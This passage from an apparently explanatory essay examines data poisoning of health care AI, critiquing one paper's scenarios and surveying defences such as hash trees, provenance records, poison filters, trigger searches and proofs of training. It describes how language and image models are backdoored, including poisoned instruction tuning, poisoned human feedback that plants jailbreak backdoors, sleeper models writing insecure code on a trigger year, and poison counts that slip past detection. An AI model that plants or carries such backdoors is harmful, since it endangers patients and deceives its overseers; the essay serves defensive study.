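| Biased triage in a crisis | Over 1 year | Nobody can audit during the crisis | Low |
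| Poisoned model from a vendor | Over 1 year | Hospitals trust the vendor | Medium |

Privacy law is a main reason for delayed detection in only one scenario, false patient histories, and its grade is low. Abtahi and colleagues also mention privacy as an obstacle in the shared network and in organ allocation.

### A compromised hospital

In the shared-network scenario, 20 to 50 hospitals use federated learning to train a model that classifies tissue samples. One compromised hospital submits poisoned updates, and the shared model starts to misclassify rare cancers at every hospital. Privacy protocols prevent the other hospitals from inspecting that hospital's data or individual updates, so they would struggle to find the source even after noticing the errors.

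The medium grade seems fair, since simulations have shown that malicious participants can get past common defences. But much of the privacy obstacle is an engineering choice, because neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires secure aggregation. The hospitals could agree to let a trusted coordinator examine individual updates, with safeguards for the patient information those updates reveal. Abtahi and colleagues recommend aggregation methods that limit the effect of unusual updates as the main defence, but the attack in their own scenario succeeds despite such methods.

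In their related example, 50 hospitals pool a million records, and one hospital contributes 250 poisoned records along with 20,000 genuine ones. They call the poison "entirely invisible to statistical anomaly detection" because it makes up only 0.025% of the pool, but it makes up about 1.2% of that hospital's records. An inspector who could recognise poisoned records on sight would need to check about 240 of the hospital's records for a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with about 12,000 from the pool.

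The hospital can do this without sharing any records, so poison is easiest to find where the privacy obstacles are smallest. This check doesn't help if the hospital itself is malicious. Abtahi and colleagues also write that a higher share of poison in a small dataset helps an attacker evade statistical detection, which seems backwards.

### False patient histories

In the other scenario, a coordinated group makes ordinary appointments and gives doctors scripted medical histories. Software that writes up consultations records what they say, and the health system later trains its models on the notes. Nobody breaks into a computer, and the visits and bills are genuine, so ordinary fraud checks might find nothing wrong. Each history is plausible on its own, and someone would have to compare many patients to see the pattern.

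Abtahi and colleagues argue that this is circular because the hospital needs a legal reason to compare the patients, but the evidence for that reason would come from the comparison. They add that anti-discrimination law and medical ethics make it difficult to treat patients as suspicious, so weaker privacy law wouldn't fully solve the problem.

They say the scenario has no precedent, which is why they graded it low. The false histories also might not change a model at all, because the records would include genuine patients with the same symptoms, whose notes might counteract the false ones. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that the scenario was hypothetical and that he wasn't suggesting such attacks were happening.

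### The estimated delays

The detection times are expert projections, not measurements from a poisoned hospital model, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that they are projections in a note on their method. However, one of their summaries lists the delays among the empirical findings. The paper also gives the usual range inconsistently, as 6 to 12 months in the abstract, 6 to 24 months in the results, and 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusion.

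A more serious problem is that the scenarios include no estimate of how long detection would take without privacy rules. Even if a poisoned model went unnoticed for a year, we wouldn't know how much of that delay was due to the GDPR. Many of the reasons for delay in the table would apply under any privacy law. For example, the United States has only about 40,000 transplants a year, so it could take years for a bias in survival rates to become statistically clear.

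Abtahi and colleagues give a real example of a harm that lasted for reasons other than privacy rules. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted for race, which delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until the adjustment was removed in 2022. The formula was public, so privacy law didn't hide it. The way hospitals are organised can also delay detection. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, warn that departments may choose AI tools on their own, which leaves nobody with a view of the risks across the hospital.

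The same gap affects their estimate for the European Health Data Space, an EU system that will connect health data on about 450 million people in 27 countries. They suggest that privacy protections could delay detection there by 12 to 24 months, but don't compare this with detection in a less restrictive system. They also suggest that the system's size could help, because disagreements between countries' models could reveal an attack on one of the models.

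### Whether 100 to 500 records are enough

Abtahi and colleagues state that 100 to 500 poisoned records can compromise health care AI regardless of the dataset's size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. Their table of evidence lists medical uses such as clinical documentation and radiology, but several of the main studies it cites did not involve medicine.

For clinical documentation, Abtahi and colleagues cite *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). That study mainly used tasks such as judging whether a review was positive or a comment was toxic. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat text that mentioned James Bond as positive. But the training data consisted of ten sets of roughly 500 examples, so about 2% of it was poisoned, and the models went through it ten times. Abtahi and colleagues also cite the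 study for federated training between hospitals, although Wan and colleagues trained their models centrally.

The evidence for clinical decision support comes from Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They poisoned the human ratings that teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. With 212 poisoned ratings, or 0.5% of the data, they could corrupt the reward model, an intermediate model that learns to imitate the raters. To make the backdoor work reliably in the finished chatbot, they had to poison about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 ratings. Fewer were enough when the attack concerned a single topic or training lasted longer. Abtahi and colleagues' figures of 100 to 250 records and less than 1% of the data are therefore too low for the general attack on a finished chatbot.

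Abtahi and colleagues claim that poisoning a medical image model takes 200 to 400 images, whether the model trains on 10,000 images or a million. To support this, they cite a later version of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), *BadNets*, in which the researchers planted backdoors in models that read handwritten digits and street signs. Those experiments can't establish that the claim holds for X-rays or tissue samples.

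Abtahi and colleagues also refer to studies in a supplement, which may support some of the figures better. The best evidence for a constant number of poisoned records is still the experiment by Souly and colleagues, and Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that its result may not extend to the much larger models that health care increasingly uses. A hospital planning its defences can reasonably assume that a few hundred poisoned records are enough for an attack, but this isn't a measured threshold for medical systems in general.

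### What the law allows

The legal argument became weaker between the preprint and the journal article. The November 2025 preprint of *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2025), which had no confidence grades, said that privacy laws "prohibit" comparing patients' visits without consent or legal cause, and called this a "catch-22". The January 2026 journal article says only that the laws "restrict" such analysis, and describes the obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

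The later wording is closer to the law. HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records without consent for its own health care operations, which include quality assessment, auditing and fraud detection. The false-history scenario takes place within a single health system, which could probably justify comparing its own patients' records on these grounds. Sharing identifiable records with another hospital for such purposes is harder, because both hospitals generally must have had a relationship with the patient. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to review system activity regularly.

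European law is less straightforward. The GDPR's recitals recognise network and information security as a legitimate interest, provided the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. But public authorities can't use that ground for their official tasks, so a public hospital would usually need another one. It would also need an exception that allows it to process health data. Abtahi and colleagues point to the exception for public health, which covers the quality and safety of care but requires a suitable EU or national law. Hospitals might therefore have a clear legal route in some countries but not in others.

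In 2018, Europe's data protection authorities endorsed guidelines on decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a patient treatment. A program that flags a group of similar notes for an analyst doesn't make that kind of decision, as long as the analyst really reviews them. Leaving the notes out of a training set wouldn't normally change the patient's care either. No data protection authority seems to have issued guidance on searching patient records for poisoned training data, so a cautious hospital lawyer would have to reason from general rules like these.

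The remaining claim is that hospitals avoid lawful searches because they fear breaking the rules. This is plausible, and overcaution may also explain part of the fall in European firms' data storage after the GDPR. But Abtahi and colleagues support the claim only with a 2019 overview of privacy and medical data by two legal scholars, not a survey of what hospitals do.

### Detection with less access to records

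Some searches might not require sharing patient records. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (Rahimian, Panny and Joshi, 2026) proposes combining differential privacy with software that documents legal compliance, so that health systems can share evidence and show that they followed the rules.

Counting patients with noise added for privacy would detect large attacks better than small ones. With a privacy budget of 0.1, the usual noise changes a count by about 10 on average. Several hundred patients with nearly identical histories would still stand out, but ten might not. In either case, the analyst would need to know which pattern to count.

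MEDLEY, the defence Abtahi and colleagues propose, also needs less access to data than their legal argument implies. It runs several different models, including older versions, on the same cases and alerts clinicians if the models' disagreements start to cluster, for instance in one demographic group. A radiology department could do this with its own scans. MEDLEY is still untested in hospitals, and it could fail if all the models learned from the same poisoned data.

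### How to test the claim

A planted-poison exercise could measure how much linking records across hospitals helps detect poisoning. Researchers would add marked false records to sealed copies of hospital data and train models that are never used in patient care. They would leave some copies clean to measure false alarms. Separate teams would search for the poison, some with linked records, some with one hospital's records at a time, and some with only summary statistics. The researchers would compare how many attacks each group found and how long the group took to find them.

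The exercise would have to be fairly large. If linked records raised the share of attacks found from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 40 planted attacks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

*SCOUT* is a partial model for testing whether privacy rules delay detection, because it compares five defences against the same planted attacks. But it does not vary the defenders' access to records.

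Even a clear result wouldn't show that privacy law stops hospitals from linking records. Researchers could ask hospitals which security searches they had considered and abandoned, and why. They could also compare hospitals before and after a regulator confirmed that such searches were lawful. If many hospitals then started searching, fear of the rules had probably been an obstacle, but if few did, a lack of money, staff or interest would be a more likely explanation.

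## Tests of verification: what hashes, records, filters and proofs can establish

Hospitals and developers can run many checks on training data without comparing patients, some without anyone reading a record. But each check tests a fairly narrow claim.

### Are these the same files?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code (32 bytes for the common standard SHA-256). The same file always gives the same code, but changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different code. If a hospital publishes the hash of each scan, a developer can download the scans, recompute the hashes, and discard any scan whose hash doesn't match.

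An attacker who can replace the scans may also be able to replace the published hashes. The hospital can prevent this by listing the files and their hashes in a manifest and signing it digitally. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the hospital's private key can produce it. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later change sign the new version. It also recommends that developers check the database's certificate before every training run and abort if the check fails.

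A long manifest is awkward if the developer only wants to check one scan. A hash tree solves this. With four scans, the hospital hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then combines them in pairs:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

H is the hash function, and the root is a single code that depends on all four scans. To prove that the third scan belongs to the dataset, the hospital supplies the scan, the hash d, and the combined hash of a and b. The developer computes the root from these and compares it with the signed one. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, the number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. A proof needs two extra hashes for a dataset of four records and about 20, or 640 bytes, for a million.

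*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a hash tree to detect changes to audio data. Each entry combines a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so changing a single label changes the root. The training program compares the root with the signed one before it loads any data. The developer can also publish the root in a public log that nobody can rewrite, so that it can't later alter the dataset unnoticed.

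Hash checks reveal only changes made after someone computed the hash. If a technician alters a scan before the hospital hashes it, the altered scan will pass. A Wikipedia snapshot that contains a vandal's edit will also match its published hash.

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a case where the owner poisons the data on purpose. A company alters driving footage so that models can't learn from it, then publishes the altered footage with a SHA-256 hash. Approved users get a secret key that detects the alteration and a program that removes it. Other users can check the hash, but a match only confirms that they have the altered footage as published.

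Hash checks also reject harmless changes. When a website resizes a photograph or saves it in another format, the hash changes although the picture looks the same. So many images in LAION-400M had changed in this way that a developer who discarded every mismatch could have lost a lot of good data.

A perceptual fingerprint is more tolerant of small changes because it is based on how a file looks or sounds. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) splits a recording into short chunks, fingerprints each one, and puts the results in a signed hash tree, so a listener can tell which part of a recording no longer matches. But a fingerprint designed to ignore small changes may also miss clean-label poisoning, which relies on changes too small for people to notice.

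### Where did the data come from, and on what terms?

Hashes don't record who collected a file or what its licence is. Dataset makers usually put this information in a separate document, which is often incomplete. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites had licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A licence is one of the easiest things to record, so records of who changed the data are probably worse.

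For photographs and recordings, the NSA recommends Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a signed record to the file. A camera can sign a picture when taking it, and editing software can add an entry for each change. According to the guidance, this information can help someone judge whether a picture is authentic, but can't establish whether it is "true". Many websites strip credentials from uploaded files, so a photograph without them isn't necessarily suspicious.

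Even a valid signature can be misleading. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon Z6III in multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued. A simpler way to get a misleading signature is to photograph an image on a screen, since the camera did take that photograph.

Better records can also conflict with privacy. A signed capture record may contain the time, place and device, which help an investigator but can also identify someone. HIPAA's de-identification rules create the same conflict for hospital scans.

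The NSA also suggests that buyers ask for a formal certificate stating that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier who has never checked for poisoned data could honestly sign one.

### Is the content harmful?

Most filters look for records that stand out from the rest. Activation Clustering, for example, runs the training images through a model, splits each class into two groups by the model's internal responses, and discards the smaller group. These methods need no prior knowledge of the attack, but they tend to remove a lot of clean data along with the poison.

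Other filters compare the data with examples already verified as clean. These filters often need hundreds or thousands of such examples, and people are bad at verifying them. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which 48 professional inspectors missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. The same study found that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than chance.

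SAGE is a filter that needs far fewer verified examples because some of those examples are confirmed poison. In the main tests, Han and colleagues used 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. Twenty were clean, two from each class, and two were poisoned.

With so few examples, a model trained to recognise poison would just memorise them. Han and colleagues instead trained a model on a different collection of pictures to judge how similar two images are. SAGE then estimates the probability that an image is poisoned from its similarity to each of the 22 examples:

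probability = (sum of the weights of the poisoned examples) / (sum of all the weights)

weight = e^(τ × similarity)

The constant τ determines how heavily the formula weights the closest examples. Suppose τ is 13, which is near the values reported for several versions of the model. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.7 to all 20 clean ones, the formula gives 57%. SAGE removes anything at 50% or above, so it would remove this image. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were only 0.85, the result would be 41% and the image would stay.

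Han and colleagues tested a filter called SAGE by putting 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10. They used three kinds of attack, each designed to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images on average in every test. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, so a third to a half of those were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15 to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Against one of the attacks, another filter, EPIC, discarded about 40% of the dataset but found fewer than 100 of the poisoned images.

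SAGE was less effective in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though the attack then succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced success rates from about 90–94% to 13–46%.

SAGE's most demanding assumption is that someone has already found two poisoned images. One percent of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would have to check about 200 images to find two. An inspector who missed 86% of them would have to check about 1,400. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an investigator has discovered an attack and wants to find the remaining poisoned images.

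The filter also depends on the clean examples being free of poison. In the three main attacks, all the poison was in one class, where it made up 10% of the images. If inspectors missed 86% of it, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one of the two "clean" examples from that class was poisoned. Han and colleagues didn't test how much such a mistake would matter. They also didn't test an attacker who makes the poisoned images less similar to one another, which they consider a more fundamental threat. They warn that SAGE may perform worse on medical images, because it learned similarity from ordinary pictures.

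The NSA guidance calls filtering training data for large general-purpose models "a best-effort endeavor". For web data, it suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. That would work better for pictures of celebrities than for family photographs, which usually appear in one place. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This advice now looks weak against simple backdoors, because 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size in the experiment that came out five months later.

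A developer can also try to limit what undetected poison could do. Sosnin and colleagues tested their certificates on retinal scans by training the last layer of a small model on a new eye condition, with 3,000 scans of that condition in each batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until an attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000. The guarantee weakened faster when the attacker could also alter the scans. In another test, the guarantee weakened as the networks grew, so it is unlikely to be useful for large models yet.

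### Was the model trained on the declared data?

A developer could show an auditor a clean dataset and train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer also hand over the training code and the versions of the model saved during training. Retraining everything would take as much computation as the original run, but the auditor can retrain a few stretches and check whether the results match the saved versions.

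The auditor can save effort because a model temporarily predicts text unusually well after training on it. If the developer used a batch of text between two saved versions, the later version should show this effect on that batch. Choi and colleagues also generate the order of the data and the model's starting point from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one record changes the entire order, so a developer can't easily invent a different dataset that would have produced the same model.

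The experiments mainly used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but also included published models with up to 1 billion. The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training when the auditor sampled 1% of the data, not counting any retraining. They detected when a developer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data in one stretch.

The method can't detect small amounts of secretly added data, so it can't detect inserted backdoors, according to Choi and colleagues. The smallest addition in their main experiment was 5% of one of the training run's 18 segments, or about 0.3% of the whole run. That is roughly 80 times the largest share made up by 250 poisoned documents in the later experiments. If the declared dataset already contains the poison, the method will correctly confirm that the model was trained on that dataset.

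The auditor also has to see the training data, which is a problem when it contains patient records. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for this access. The developer commits to a dataset, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree, and then proves that running the declared training procedure on that dataset produced the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines three requirements: an honest developer can always produce a valid proof, a dishonest developer can't produce one, and the proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond what the developer has published.

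These proofs take a lot of computation because they have to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. *zkDL* (2023) reported proving a training step in under a second for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that another system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model of similar size. The largest model for which training steps have been proved seems to be the one in *VeriLoRA* (2025), with 13 billion parameters, but that proof covers only a form of fine-tuning in which most of the model stays fixed.

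| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | A full training step | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | A full training step | About 10 million parameters | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | A fine-tuning step | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on a text | 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes |

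These times come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only a rough guide. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total and fits on one processor only because the software handles one layer at a time. Nobody has come close to proving the full training of a leading language model.

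Replaying the training takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that, for a small image model, an audit by repeating the training was about 220 times more efficient. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer fixes the dataset and starting model with hash-tree roots before training begins, and a committee later replays parts of the run. But the auditor or committee needs access to the records to replay the training.

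Liang and colleagues reduce the computation by having the developer instead prove how well the finished model predicts text chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The proof takes the same time however long the training lasted, but it doesn't show which data the developer used. The reported times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof.

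Even a perfect proof of training assumes that the committed dataset is sound. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly treats the dataset as authenticated and excludes attacks in which the developer forges it. A hospital could commit to an archive that includes the technician's altered scans, train on it as declared, and produce a valid proof.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the model, and auditors can later request the result of a calculation on them. An auditor might be able to run a poison filter on patient records this way without seeing the records, but only a filter that someone has already designed. Other proofs show that a participant added the noise that differential privacy requires, which would stop a malicious hospital from skipping it. However, Xia and colleagues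 report that these proofs take 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training record, even for models with at most 11 million parameters.

### Does the finished model misbehave?

A hospital that buys a model may have no access to its training data, so it can test only the model. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for hidden triggers in image models. For each possible answer, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for any picture. If the model has a backdoor, one answer usually needs a much smaller patch than the others, because the attacker trained the model to give that answer when it sees a small trigger.

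Neural Cleanse is most effective when the trigger is a small patch in a fixed position. It was one of the four defences that failed in Emily Wenger's face-recognition experiments, which used physical objects as triggers. A face-recognition model may have thousands of possible answers, one for each person, and the search has to cover all of them. The method might find nothing in the radiology model that misses cancers in one demographic group, because there is no patch to find. The hospital would do better to compare the model's errors across groups on scans it trusts.

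Triggers in language models are harder to search for. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and found that ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In later work, they used a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when the models would misbehave. But the researchers had built the backdoors themselves, and it isn't clear that the method would find one planted by someone else.

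In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect. The trainer in their proof controls the whole training process, so the result is a reason to be careful about vendors, but it doesn't show that a technician could do the same by altering a few scans.

### When a patient asks for erasure

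Suppose the patient whose scan is third in the four-scan tree withdraws consent, and the hospital deletes the scan. If it also deletes the scan's hash, c, it can no longer prove that the fourth scan is in the dataset, because that proof requires c. The hospital could build a new tree from the remaining three scans and sign the new root. But a model trained earlier would still be linked to the old root, which would no longer match any dataset the hospital could produce. The simplest solution is to delete the scan and keep its hash.

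The hash may still be personal data, however. In 2014, the EU's data protection authorities classified hashing as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation. Although a hash can't be reversed directly, someone can guess an input, hash it and compare the results. English patients have ten-digit NHS numbers, so there are at most ten billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can test billions of short inputs a second.

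A lung scan contains too much detail to guess, but someone else may have a copy, such as another hospital that treated the patient. They could hash their copy to find out whether the patient was in the dataset. If each entry also includes a label, as in the *Poisoned Acoustics* design, someone with the scan and the identifier could learn the diagnosis by hashing them with "cancer" and then with "no cancer" to see which hash matches.

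The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before it computes the hash. Without the salt, nobody can test a guess. When a patient asks for erasure, the hospital deletes the scan and its salt but keeps the hash, so the tree can still be used to check the other patients' scans. It must also track down any copies of the salt it has given to auditors. Each record needs its own salt, because the hospital couldn't delete a shared one without losing the ability to check the remaining scans.

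It is not settled whether this satisfies the GDPR. In 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority said that deleting the secret behind such a hash comes close to the effect of erasure, but left open whether the two are legally equivalent. The EU court's ruling on pseudonymised data suggests that the answer may also depend on who holds the hash. The hash is probably personal data for the hospital while the hospital has the salt, but may not be for an auditor who never had it. No regulator seems to have ruled on hash trees for AI training data.

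An investigator also can't determine from the salted hash whether the deleted scan was poisoned. A trusted auditor could partly make up for this by checking scans before the hospital deletes them and signing a statement of the results, but the auditor would need a legal basis to read the records.

Confidential computing would let the hospitals check scans without showing them to an auditor. A protected part of a processor, called an enclave, keeps data encrypted in memory and issues a signed statement of which program it is running. Fifty hospitals could send encrypted scans to an enclave that runs a filter and reports only which scans look suspicious. The enclave could also inspect each hospital's model updates, which secure aggregation hides from the coordinator. Xia and colleagues describe this approach as fast but note that users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the software in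 the enclave.

The hospitals may also have to trust whoever owns the building where the machine is kept. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. Anyone who has those keys can forge the statement that the right program is running. Hospitals that don't trust the coordinator would need to keep the machine somewhere the coordinator's staff can't open it.
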